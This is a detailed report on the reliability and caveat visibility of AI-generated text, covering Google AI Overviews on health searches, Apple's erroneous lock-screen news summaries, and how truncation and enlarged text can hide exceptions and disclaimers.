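The 26.6 percent figure for health is based on only 278 trending queries. In a larger analysis by Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, 44.1 percent of medical queries produced an overview, according to Search Engine Journal. People worried about their own health often type whole questions ("can I eat cheese with pancreatic cancer"), so their searches probably produce overviews more often than the trending queries did.

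### How closely they follow their sources

To test the accuracy of overviews, Xu and colleagues had a program open each one fully and split it into single factual claims. A language model then compared each claim with the pages the overview cited. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's judgments and agreed with 98.

Of 98,020 claims, 11 percent did not match the cited pages. None of the cited pages contained the statement for 7 percent of all claims. A cited page contradicted 2.7 percent of claims, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4 percent. The program could not read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every mismatched claim in the overviews that cited them, the mismatch rate would fall to about 5 percent.

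Health did best of the 19 subjects, with 94.8 percent of claims matching. If each health overview had 13 claims, and each claim independently had a 5.2 percent chance of a mismatch, half of the overviews would contain at least one. The same calculation for all subjects predicts 78 percent, but the actual figure was 58 percent because mismatches tend to cluster in the same overviews. The figure for health is therefore probably below half, though still a large minority.

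These figures can't be used directly as e, the chance of an error, because an unsupported claim may be true and a claim that matches its source may still mislead. The liver ranges, for example, might have passed this test if the cited page gave the same ranges. The test also couldn't separate mismatches that matter to a patient from trivial ones.

Grossman and colleagues found that overviews were about equally common on phones and desktops (51.5 and 52.2 percent of the real users' queries) but cited different sources. The researchers scored the similarity of two lists of sources from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top of the list. When the same query was run twice, the lists scored 0.69 if both runs were on the same kind of device and 0.53 if one was on a phone and the other on a desktop. For ordinary search results, the scores were 0.86 and 0.79.

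The text probably differs too. When the researchers slightly reworded queries, overviews whose sources changed more also changed more in their text (a correlation of 0.62). Someone who reads an overview on her phone and repeats the search on a laptop may therefore get a different answer. That could alert her to an error or prevent her from finding the passage she wanted to check. The Guardian also got different summaries from the same search at different times.

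### Who opens a source

Readers who doubt an overview can open one of the pages it cites, but people rarely open them. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center recorded a month of web browsing by their panel, including 91,121 visits to Google result pages. People clicked on a cited source in about 1 percent of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of pages with an overview and 16 percent of pages without one.

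The 1 percent may be slightly too low. The researchers collected the result pages again in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some overviews may have changed. They also recorded only the first three sources in each overview, so clicks on any others didn't count. Browsing records can't show whether overviews cause people to click less, although the difference remained after the researchers allowed for query type and each person's habits. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, provides better evidence on cause. In it, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent, and people were no more satisfied with their searches.

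If people open a page in at most 9 percent of visits (1 plus 8), no more than 9 percent can be checking the overview that way. At a success rate k of 80 percent, they would find about 7 percent of errors. The harm formula gave a much higher figure for a caveat that 80 percent of readers notice, with 24 percent of all readers going on to check. People can also check by searching again or asking a doctor, and most of the panel had probably never seen the disclaimer. A prominent disclaimer might increase clicks, but these data only show what happens without one.

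On a phone, the "Show more" button can hide the sources as well as the disclaimer. Chapekis and colleagues note that a desktop page highlighted up to three sources beside the overview, while a phone might not display any until the user clicked the button. A phone user who read only the summary might see neither the warning nor the links needed to act on it.

People who skip the overview and open the first ordinary result reach fairly credible websites, on average. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1 using ratings by experts and the public. The first result averaged 0.777, and the overview's sources for the same searches averaged 0.740. The difference is small, but it means readers can check an overview without finding its own links.

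### Changes to the page since February

Google has kept changing the page, and it isn't clear whether the health disclaimer is still where the Guardian found it. *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in August that some overviews now opened automatically, pushing the ordinary results further down. If Google did this for health searches, readers would not have to click to reach a disclaimer at the end, but they would still have to scroll past the longer text.

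The "Show more" button remained in September, though Google was testing a version labelled "Loading...". Schwartz (2026), who reported the test in *Google Testing Replacing Show More Button On AI Overviews With Loading*, still saw "Show more" himself. Readers have even less reason to press a button labelled "Loading...". Southern (2026) reported in August, in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*, that Google had also begun to put layouts that AI builds for each query into overviews. If the layout changes with the query, a disclaimer may not have a fixed position for readers to learn.

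Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, found that in October the heading "AI Overview" was missing on desktops, but not on phones, from some overviews about films and television shows. He suspected a bug, as had happened before. The heading is the first thing on the page that identifies the text as AI-written, so desktop readers got less information than phone readers.

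None of these reports mentions the health disclaimer. Google may have moved it or left it in place.

### Regulators and a court

The main regulatory action on AI Overviews in 2026 has been about publishers. On 3 June, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed its first rules on Google's search service. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers control the use of their content in its AI features and to explain how it uses that content. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to explain how it monitors the accuracy of its attributions and how it approaches factuality, and to provide figures on views and clicks. Those figures combine features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, so they won't show how often people check a health answer.

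Google now has a page, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, that tells website owners how it checks its answers and links and what they can do if it misattributes their content. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that readers have nothing comparable. When AI health advice harms someone, there is no record outside the company, no channel for reporting it and no way for independent researchers to measure the consequences. This lack of data would explain why the Guardian's evidence consists of wrong answers and expert warnings rather than a count of injured patients.

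A German court has dealt more directly with who should catch the errors. Two publishers sued after overviews associated them with scams. On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop showing most of the claims. Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information and was liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The court disagreed, because the overviews reworded the results and contained statements found on none of the linked pages. It added that Google could check an overview against its source pages, as Xu and colleagues did for 98,020 claims.

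The court also rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). A caveat is partly a request that readers do this checking, and few open a source. But the case was about the reputation of two companies, and neither the court nor the CMA's requirement settled where a health disclaimer has to appear, which is a question for disclosure law.

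## Apple's AI summaries of news notifications

An AI Overview appears on Google's own page, normally under a heading that identifies it. Apple's AI summaries of news alerts appeared on iPhone lock screens under the names and icons of the news organisations that had sent the alerts. When several notifications from one app pile up, Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, uses a language model on the phone to condense them into a line or two. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* describes the summary as sitting at the top of the stack. Tapping it opens the original alerts.

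### False headlines under the BBC's name

In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence reached British phones, its summary of three BBC alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. Mangione, who was in custody accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself. The other two items in the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. A similar error had already appeared in the United States, where a summary of New York Times alerts on 21 November included "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot of that summary.

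On 3 January 2025, a summary wrongly stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship. BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* explains that he had won the semi-final the night before and had yet to play Michael van Gerwen in the final. Some users of the BBC's sport app received a different summary that day, which was right about Littler but also stated that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the original story seems to have been about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player who is openly gay.

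The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January. By 7 January, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025), Apple had promised an update in the coming weeks to make clear when AI had written a summary. Critics thought this was too little, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, had already asked Apple to withdraw the feature. In mid-January, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicised summaries for all other apps, as BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. By then, journalists and social media users had also found false summaries of Sky News and Washington Post notifications.

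### How the feature came back

News summaries returned in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, then the next version of the iPhone's software. Users could switch them on or off for each category of app, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Only the news and entertainment category had a warning. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes its red text: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information."

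Apple also changed the summaries themselves. 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* describes the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" on every news summary, in addition to the italics used for all summaries. With the first summarised group of alerts from a news app, iOS showed a prompt about whether to keep summarising that app, with the buttons "Turn Off" and "Continue". Pressing either button permanently dismissed the prompt.

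Accounts differ on whether people had to opt in to news summaries. MacRumors reports that people had a choice, while iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reports that the summaries would turn on automatically for people who updated and turned on Apple Intelligence. Both may be right. According to the January release notes, which MacTrast reproduced, users who had opted in would see news summaries again when the feature returned. Some people may therefore have got them back because of a choice they made before the false headlines.

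Apple still offers the feature. According to Apple's current *iPhone User Guide*, for iOS 27, the phone can summarise long or stacked notifications, and users choose which apps to include. The instructions don't mention errors or describe how Apple marks a summary. Lane (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, a blog post for Courier, which sells notification software, says that the italics and the label are the only signs that Apple has altered a publisher's text, and that publishers can't opt out. She was writing in July, before iOS 27 came out, so Apple may have changed the marks since.

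### What compression does to a headline

The Mangione summary covered three stories in 19 words. In a summary that short, losing a single qualifier can make the news false. "Arrest warrant" became "arrested", and a semi-final win became a championship win. The Nadal error was different because the model kept "Brazilian tennis player" but applied it to the wrong man. The BBC doesn't explain where Nadal's name came from. It might have come from another alert in the stack, since a model that merges several stories can mix up their names.

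In *AI Summaries*, Mantia (2025) argued that Apple was shortening text that editors had already shortened. If only three lines fit, he would show three headlines with their ends cut off, so that every word shown would be the publisher's.

A summary can also add details. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model behind the summaries with deliberately ambiguous texts. In 70,000 of them, a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs, as in "the doctor told the nurse that she was late". The summary picked one of the two in 77 percent of cases, and 67 percent of those choices followed gender stereotypes, which is about half of all the summaries. In 900 ambiguous social situations, the model invented a connection 15 percent of the time. A Google model a third of its size did so in 6 percent of cases, so model size alone doesn't explain the errors.

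These rates don't measure how often summaries of real notifications are wrong. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* points out that AI Forensics wrote the texts for the test, and that real messages may contain fewer ambiguous pronouns. Apple has also introduced new models since. According to Lane, people in Apple's own tests preferred the new on-device model more than twice as often as the old one, though preference doesn't measure accuracy. Still, the test shows a kind of error that readers are unlikely to catch. If a summary changes "She was late" to "The nurse was late," the reader has no reason to wonder who was late.

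### What truncation does to a health answer

Cutting text short is more predictable than summarising it, because the end always goes first. The table shows an invented answer to a question about ibuprofen, with the exception last, and a version with the same words in a different order. Both are 221 characters long. The ellipsis doesn't count towards the limit.

| Limit | Exception last | Exception first |
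|---|---|---|
| None | For a headache or a sore back, most adults can take one or two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets up to three times a day with food, for up to ten days, unless they have had a stomach ulcer or take a blood thinner such as warfarin. | Unless they take a blood thinner such as warfarin or have had a stomach ulcer, most adults can take one or two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets up to three times a day with food, for up to ten days, for a headache or a sore back. |
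| 180 characters | For a headache or a sore back, most adults can take one or two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets up to three times a day with food, for up to ten days, unless they have had a stomach ulcer… | Unless they take a blood thinner such as warfarin or have had a stomach ulcer, most adults can take one or two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets up to three times a day with food, for up to… |
| 90 characters | For a headache or a sore back, most adults can take one or two 200 mg ibuprofen tablets up… | Unless they take a blood thinner such as warfarin or have had a stomach ulcer, most adults… |

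Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. If the warfarin exception comes last, a warfarin patient who reads the 90-character version sees permission to take ibuprofen with no conditions. The 180-character version may mislead her more, because naming one exception makes the list look complete. That exception is for ulcers, which she has never had, and only the ellipsis suggests that anything is missing.

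If the exception comes first, the 90-character version warns the person it applies to but tells everyone else nothing useful. That is inconvenient, but nobody could mistake it for a complete answer, so people who want the advice have to open the rest. At 180 characters, this order cuts off the ten-day limit. Since something has to come last, a writer can choose the detail whose loss would do the least harm. For most readers, a missing time limit matters less on the first day than a missing drug interaction.

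An answer written for the smaller space works better than either cut version. "Most adults can take ibuprofen, but not with blood thinners or after a stomach ulcer" fits in 90 characters, though it leaves out the dose. This works only when there are few exceptions. A full answer would also have to mention pregnancy, asthma and kidney disease, and the exceptions alone would soon fill the box. Enlarged text makes the problem worse because fewer characters fit.

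A language model asked to shorten the first version might produce "Adults can take ibuprofen for headaches and back pain." This loses as much as the 90-character cut, but it ends in a full stop, so the reader can't tell that the original was longer. Lane advises companies to put the main point first because models, like truncation, tend to keep the opening of a message and drop the end. She also quotes Apple's design guidelines, in which Apple tells developers not to truncate their notifications, though its own summaries have a similar effect after the notifications are sent.

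### Whether people open the full text

Checking a notification summary ought to be easier than checking any other AI answer. The original alerts are one tap away, and comparing a summary with three headlines takes a few seconds. In the harm formula, k, the chance that a check finds the error, would be close to 1 for any mistake that the summary introduced. Checking a health overview is much harder because the reader has to find a reliable page and understand it.

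The harm therefore depends almost entirely on c, the share of readers who check, and the feature discourages checking. Apple describes the summaries as a way to scan for key details, and people who open every stack to compare the headlines would save time by switching the summaries off. A short false item also gives readers little reason to look further. A darts fan who knew that the final was that evening would probably have questioned the Littler summary, but somebody with no interest in darts would have had no reason to doubt it or tap on it.

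The figures on how often people open the full text come from search pages, where people in the Pew Research Center's panel clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1 percent of visits. People who glance at a lock screen may be even less likely to open the original because, unlike searchers, they may not be looking for anything in particular.

For BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 British adults in May 2025 and timed their answers to identify the instinctive ones. Sixty-four percent instinctively agreed that it was important to watch out for errors in AI content in general, but only 38 percent instinctively said they would question the information in an AI summary. Even the lower figure is self-reported. In one of six online workshops held alongside the survey, a man over 55 said that most people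 skim and miss small errors.

It is harder to establish what people remember of a false summary. BBC and Ipsos warn that a wrong date in the first version of a story can stick in a reader's mind before any correction arrives. That is plausible, but they asked about trust and blame and did not test memory. Later news would have corrected many readers' belief that Mangione had shot himself. A false summary of a minor story, such as one about a local councillor, may get no follow-up coverage, and the reader may have swiped away the original alert by the time she mentions the story to a friend.

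In the survey, the share of people who instinctively disagreed that they trusted AI to summarise the news rose by 11 percentage points after a specific warning that AI summaries may contain mistakes. This could lead people to check summaries more, or simply to doubt correct ones more. In the workshops, the researchers saw some people go back to skimming when a later summary looked clean and cited familiar names.

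### Who gets the blame

A false summary under the BBC's icon misreports the event and wrongly attributes the claim to the BBC, which never published it. The attribution makes the error more believable, because readers who trust the BBC have less reason to doubt it. Even a careful reader might take the icon as proof that an editor had already checked the news.

The icon also affects whom people blame for errors. In the survey, 35 percent instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. When Ipsos asked who was at fault for a particular error, 13 percent put a high degree of blame on the news provider, compared with 20 percent for the technology and 18 percent for the company behind it. People tended to fault the AI for a wrong date, but they shifted more of the blame to the named source when a mistake changed the meaning of a story, as in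 the Mangione summary. In BBC research cited by the EBU and BBC, 42 percent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

All of these answers concern assistants such as ChatGPT, which write under their own names and cite the news outlet as a source. Apple's lock-screen summaries put the outlet's name where an author's name would go, so the outlet probably got a larger share of the blame for errors. Assistants also often get attribution wrong. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged four assistants' answers to questions about the news. Sourcing was the largest cause of serious problems, affecting 31 percent of responses, while 20 percent had accuracy problems.

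The outlet also has difficulty correcting a mistake. BBC News thinks that most people's summaries are unique, because each phone summarises whichever alerts have piled up on it. The two accounts of Littler's progress on 3 January fit that explanation. Editors can correct a false headline on a website for all its readers, but a false summary may appear on only a handful of phones, and the publisher learns of it only if someone takes a screenshot. Users could report a bad summary to Apple, but as of January 2025 Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received.

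### The icon, the italics and the label

When the false headlines appeared, Apple marked summaries with a small icon at the start of the text. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* called the icon easy to miss and doubted that many iPhone owners knew what it meant. Readers who missed it saw the publisher's name and logo and a sentence in ordinary type.

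Italics are easier to see, but readers have to guess what they mean. Print has long used them for emphasis, titles and foreign words, not to mark machine-written text. iDownloadBlog expected some people to wonder why only part of their notifications were in italics. heise online's *iOS 18.3* objected that users couldn't deduce from italics alone that a summary might contain errors. Italics also stand out only beside ordinary type, so if every alert on the screen is a summary, the reader has nothing to compare them with. These are arguments rather than test results, but they are strong enough that anyone relying on a type style as a warning should have to show that readers understand it.

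The label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" is a clear improvement because it corrects the mistake about who wrote the summary, at least for readers who know that Apple Intelligence is AI. iClarified spotted it in January 2025 on alerts from Apple's own News app, in a test version of iOS 18.3, and thought it made the AI's role unmistakable. Whether the label makes readers more careful depends on what they believe about AI. In the BBC and Ipsos survey, just over a third of adults, and half of those under 35, trusted AI to summarise information accurately. One participant in the workshops expected the right answer from AI "no matter what", and the label may make a reader like him trust the summary more.

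Small labels have also worked poorly on phones, as Amazeen's experiment with labelled advertisements showed. But Apple's label sits beside a line or two of text rather than a whole article, so a reader has less to search through.

Apple's only direct statement that a summary may change the meaning of a headline is the red warning at set-up. Users see it once, among the screens that follow a software update and before the summaries begin. iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* found no further explicit warning about news after that screen. In the version iClarified saw, the question about whether to continue included the line "Summaries may contain errors", but it too disappears after one answer. Someone who accepted the summaries in September and reads a false one in March sees only italics and the name of Apple's AI, and has to remember the warning.

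## Answers read in enlarged text

The ibuprofen example used limits of 180 and 90 characters for every reader, but in practice the limits depend on text size, which many people change.

### How many people enlarge their text

The most often quoted figure for how many people change their text size comes from Q42, a Dutch app developer that anonymously recorded which accessibility settings people used in some of its clients' apps. According to Sigute's *Accessible Text Scaling for Android*, Q42 found that 33 percent of 1.5 million iOS users had changed their text size. Twenty percent had made it larger and 13 percent smaller. The article is undated, but researchers were citing the same figures by 2022.

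By spring 2023, Q42 was collecting data from more than two million iPhone and Android users, and Appt, a Dutch website about accessible apps, was publishing the results. The newest figure is from March 2026, when the developer of Widgetsmith, an app for customising the iPhone home screen, reported that 18 percent of its users had their text above the default size (Smith, 2026).

| Source | Date | Users | Larger than default | Smaller than default |
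|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q42, according to Sigute | 2022 or earlier | iOS, Netherlands | 20% | 13% |
| Appt | Spring 2023 | iOS, Netherlands | 23.8% | 11.1% |
| Appt | Spring 2023 | Android, Netherlands | 23.3% | 13.6% |
| Smith | March 2026 | Widgetsmith on iPhone | 18% | Not reported |

None of these samples represents phone users in general. Q42 counted users of its clients' apps, so the apparent rise on iOS from 20 to 23.8 percent may only mean that it had added different apps. People who install an app to redecorate their home screen are probably younger than average. Near vision declines from middle age, so more than one in five people asking about warfarin probably use enlarged text.

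In Appt's data, 15 percent of Android users had increased the display size, which enlarges everything on the screen, including buttons and icons. The iPhone equivalent, Display Zoom, is much rarer. Smith found it on 1.9 percent of iPhones overall, but on 4.9 percent of those in the SE range, which have some of the smallest screens, and only 0.9 percent of the Pro range. Some people with small screens are therefore fitting even less on them.

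These figures don't measure how much people enlarge their text. Few probably go as far as 200 percent, because the ordinary iOS text slider stops at about 135 percent (body text of 23 points instead of 17) and the larger sizes need a separate switch.

### Longer pages and fuller boxes

At magnification m, where m is 2 at 200 percent, each letter is m times as wide, so a line of fixed width holds 1/m as many letters and the text needs m times as many lines. Each line is also m times as tall, so the text takes up m² times the height.

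The 221-character ibuprofen answer that ends with the warfarin exception takes six lines on a phone that fits 42 characters per line at the default text size. At 200 percent, it takes 12 lines of up to 21 characters, each twice as tall, so it takes up four times the height.

If an answer exactly fills its box at the default size and the reader enlarges the text by a factor of m, a box limited to six lines can grow taller with the letters but shows only about 1/m of the text, while a box of fixed height shows about 1/m².

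| Text size | Lines needed | Height compared with default | Last line shown in a six-line box | Last whole line shown in a fixed-height box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 | "as warfarin." | "as warfarin." |
| 135% | 8 | 1.8 | "have had a stomach ulcer or" | "three times a day with food," |
| 200% | 12 | 4 | "to three times a day" | "adults can take one" |
| 300% | 18 | 9 | "two 200 mg" | "or a sore" |

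When text is enlarged to just 135 percent, the six-line box still shows the ulcer exception but no longer shows the warfarin exception, as in the 180-character version. A designer who checked the box only at the default size would see nothing wrong.

When text isn't in a box, enlarging it can instead push a caveat off the screen. Suppose an answer fills 0.6 of the screen at the default size, with a caveat directly beneath it, so the reader sees both without scrolling. At 135 percent the answer fills 1.1 screens, and the caveat is just below the first screen. At 200 percent the answer fills 2.4 screens, and the caveat is on the third. At 300 percent the caveat is on the sixth.

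In general, if an answer fills a fraction f of the screen, its caveat moves off the bottom once the text magnification m exceeds 1/√f. For f = 0.6, this happens at 129 percent. If the answer fills only a quarter of the screen, the caveat stays in view up to 200 percent, so caveats in short answers stay visible at quite large magnifications.

If three in four readers go on to each further screen, 56 percent would reach the caveat at 200 percent text size and 24 percent at 300 percent, which could lower n, the chance that a reader notices the caveat. Under the earlier guesses, readers catch at most 24 percent of errors when everyone sees the caveat. That ceiling would fall to about 14 percent at the 200 percent size and 6 percent at the 300 percent size. The three-in-four figure is also a guess, and it may be too low for people who always read large text, because they are used to scrolling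 and have to scroll anyway to finish the answer. The eye-tracking studies of search pages help little here because they didn't test people at enlarged sizes.

Zooming in a desktop browser at first lengthens an answer less than enlarging the text on a phone does. If the answer's column takes up half the window, it can widen as the letters grow, so the lines break in the same places and the height only doubles at 200 percent. Beyond that, the column can't widen further, and the height again grows with the square of the zoom level. At 400 percent, the answer is eight times its original height, compared with sixteen times on a phone.

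A caveat above the answer stays at the top of the page at every text size, but it takes space from the answer. On a phone that shows 28 lines at the default size, an 80-character caveat needs two lines. At 300 percent, it needs at least six of the nine lines on the screen. A notice fixed to the bottom edge also takes space, and it stays there while the reader scrolls. If it covers 3 percent of the screen at the default size, it covers 12 percent with text at 200 percent and 27 percent with text at 300 percent.

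### Settings that apps ignore and boxes that don't grow

These calculations assume that the app responds to the reader's setting. On iPhones, a system called Dynamic Type passes the chosen size to each app. Apple's *Larger Text evaluation criteria* lists the AX3 step at more than 200 percent and the top step, AX5, at more than 300 percent for body text. Android has one slider for font size, which goes up to 200 percent, and another for display size. Google's *Change text & display settings* warns that the font size setting "doesn't apply to some apps". Browsers have their own zoom controls.

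An Android developer can measure text in two units, which are the same size until the reader changes the font setting. Only one of them grows with that setting, and Sigute ranks using the fixed unit as the most common fault. The screen looks tidy, but the text doesn't get larger for the reader who enlarged it.

Well-resourced health services have this problem too. According to NHS England's accessibility statement, reviewed in December 2025, changing a phone's text size doesn't affect all the text in the NHS App, which patients in England use to reach health services. The fault doesn't occur in a web browser. The NHS considers Apple responsible for fixing some of the affected text on iPhones.

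Other apps enlarge the letters but not the space around them. In a 2026 session for developers, Apple warned that fixed sizes or limits in a layout can cut text short or clip it. Sigute gives the example of text 48 units high in a box 32 units high, which hides the lower part of the word. Giving the box a minimum height instead of a fixed one solves this. Some designers shrink the text until the whole sentence fits, but the reader may have enlarged it because she couldn't read smaller letters.

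Shortening text with an ellipsis looks neater than cutting it off mid-letter, but it can hide just as much. Sigute shows an error message that loses the number at its end when the text is enlarged. A permanent notice could also lose its ending. If an app put "ChatGPT can make mistakes" on a single line that holds 42 characters at the default text size, the whole notice would fit. At 200 percent, the line would hold 21 characters and the notice would read "ChatGPT can make mis…".

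### How often enlarged screens lose content

In *The Metamorphosis*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2022) randomly chose 200 well-maintained open-source Android apps, each with more than 1,000 downloads. They took 476 pairs of screenshots, each with one at the default scale and one at the largest. Three people checked every pair and counted a screen as faulty only if all three agreed.

The researchers found faults on 96 of the enlarged screens (20.1 percent), from 60 of the 200 apps. On 60 percent of the faulty screens, or about 12 percent of all the enlarged screens, some of the information inside a component had disappeared completely, and they note that users might not realise it was missing. On 23 percent of the faulty screens, a whole component was missing and scrolling couldn't bring it back.

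These rates are for the largest setting, so they overstate what someone at 135 percent would encounter. The apps were also open-source, and large companies may test their products more thoroughly. But ArcTouch, which sells app development, tested leading apps in 2025 and found that some didn't support the phone's font settings, even though they used standard components.

Su and colleagues also wrote a program, dVermin, that finds these faults by comparing the same screen at the default size and a larger one. It pairs each element with its enlarged counterpart, then checks whether any elements overlap or cut each other off only at the larger size. It also compares the area that the letters cover at each size. Letters m times as large should cover m² times the area, so any other result suggests a fault, such as a missing line.

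dVermin was right about 97 percent of the screens it marked as faulty, and it missed 3 percent of the faulty ones. It also found 21 faults that nobody had reported, and the developers confirmed or fixed 20 of them. In *SoK*, a review of accessibility tools, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the later tools AccessiText, which detects faults in how apps display text, and ScaleFix, which repairs scaling faults automatically.

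The program wouldn't help much with caveats, though. When it compares the area of the letters, it ignores text that ends in an ellipsis, and it doesn't count content as cut off if the reader can scroll to it. These rules make sense for finding bugs, but a notice shortened to "ChatGPT can make mis…" would pass the check on letter area, and a caveat on the sixth screen wouldn't count as a fault.

### What the accessibility standard requires

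Most laws on accessible websites refer to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes. Three WCAG criteria concern the size and layout of text, and all three are at Level AA, the middle of three levels of strictness.

Criterion 1.4.4 requires that readers can enlarge text to 200 percent without losing content or functions, except for captions and images of text. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.4 Resize Text (Level AA)* lists clipped, truncated or obscured text as a failure, but a page passes if one method of enlarging works. A page whose text doesn't respond to the phone's text-size setting can therefore meet the criterion if browser zoom enlarges it properly, as happens with NHS services on the web.

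Criterion 1.4.10 covers reflow, which means rearranging a page into one column so that people can read enlarged text without scrolling sideways. A page must keep all its content and functions at a width of 320 CSS pixels, the unit web designers use for apparent size. That width is equivalent to a 1,280-pixel window at 400 percent zoom. Content that needs two dimensions, such as maps and data tables, may still scroll both ways.

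Criterion 1.4.12 protects people who need more space between letters and lines, including some with dyslexia. Nothing may disappear when a reader sets line spacing to 1.5 times the font size, the space after paragraphs to 2 times, letter spacing to 0.12 times and word spacing to 0.16 times. If an average letter is half as wide as the font size, the letter and word spacing alone make the text take up about 30 percent more lines.

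All three criteria are about loss of content, and moving content doesn't count as loss, however far it moves. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.10 Reflow (Level AA)* states that a page may relocate content on a small screen as long as people can still get to it.

W3C's example of a laptop at 400 percent zoom shows how great that distance can be. The browser's toolbars leave a viewport of 318 by 236 CSS pixels, which fits fewer than ten lines of about 40 characters in ordinary web text. A 160-word answer, about the length of the AI Overviews in the Melbourne eye-tracking study, needs two and a half such screens, so a caveat at the end is on the third screen, or on the fourth if the reader also uses the wider spacing. A page like this can satisfy all three criteria.

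A caveat behind a "Show more" button can also pass W3C's criteria. Under the reflow criterion, W3C accepts shortened text if the page has a way to reveal the rest. For text spacing, W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.12 Text Spacing (Level AA)* allows an ellipsis if the full text is still available, such as when the reader selects it. The guidance on enlarged text adds that something other than the cut itself must show that there is more text. Google's health disclaimer was already behind a button at the default size, so enlarging the page hid nothing more.

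Keeping a notice always in view can conflict with the same guidance. W3C warns that elements fixed to the screen can make enlarged pages difficult or impossible to read, and strongly suggests letting them scroll away on small viewports or letting the reader hide them. In the 236-pixel viewport, a two-line notice would take up about a fifth of the height. If the notice scrolls with the page instead, a designer may place it at the end of the answer, several screens down. A short notice at the start of the answer avoids both problems.

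Apple lets developers indicate in the App Store that an app supports "Larger Text" if users can enlarge its text to at least 200 percent, or to the largest size the system offers. Apple warns against overlapping text and truncation that makes text unreadable or ambiguous, and any truncated text must be available in full elsewhere. Features such as the iPhone's built-in magnifier don't count, because they work whatever the developer does. Apple recommends testing at every size, including the largest.

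Apple advises developers to enlarge the main content before repeated, predictable navigation, and shows a screen on which the "Back" and "Edit" buttons stay small. A standing notice that the AI can make mistakes is also repeated and predictable, so a designer could easily treat it like navigation and leave it small while the answer grows. That would fail WCAG's 200 percent rule unless another method of enlarging the notice worked. Apple's criteria emphasize body text, so an app with a tiny notice might still get the label.

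### Reading through a small window

Low vision is a loss of sight that ordinary glasses can't fully correct. In WebAIM's *Survey of Users with Low Vision #2 Results*, 48 percent of respondents used magnification software or system settings, 44 percent used browser zoom and 37 percent used the browser's text size setting, so many must have used more than one. Over 80 percent of the 248 people who named their main device mostly used a desktop or laptop computer, so figures on phone settings miss much of this group.

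A screen magnifier enlarges the screen image without rearranging it, so the reader sees a quarter of the screen at 200 percent and a sixteenth at 400 percent. A notice fixed to the bottom edge stays on screen for other readers, but is outside the magnified area most of the time. The reader sees it only when moving the magnified area there, for instance to type the next question.

Gallardo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Manual Navigation*, tested how much zooming and dragging hinder reading. Participants read aloud all the headlines on newspaper pages and looked for particular articles. On some pages the headlines were too small to read comfortably, so participants had to zoom in and drag the page around. Other pages had enlarged headlines and a rearranged layout, so nobody needed to zoom. Participants with normal vision used a small screen, and those with low vision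 used a large one.

On the large-print pages, participants read 18 percent faster and located articles 30 percent faster. They also found the work less demanding and went through the page in a more natural order. Looking for an article resembles looking for a source link to check an answer, so zooming probably slows checking and lowers c, the share of readers who check. Gallardo and colleagues didn't test this, and their pages contained several articles, whereas an AI answer is usually one column that a reader can follow from top to bottom.

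Their large-print layout also showed fewer lines of each article to make room for bigger headlines. That suits a newspaper page, where a reader picks a story and opens it. In an AI answer, the missing lines could contain the exception or the caveat.

Xiong and colleagues recommend at least 13 characters per line for fluent reading, with letters above the smallest size at which a person reads at full speed. Beckmann and colleagues found that people who use video magnifiers read more slowly unless they see more than about ten characters at a time. A phone that fits 42 characters per line by default fits 13 or 14 at the largest iOS text size, which is right at the minimum that Xiong and colleagues recommend. Someone who needs still larger letters has to accept shorter lines or drag a magnifier along each one.

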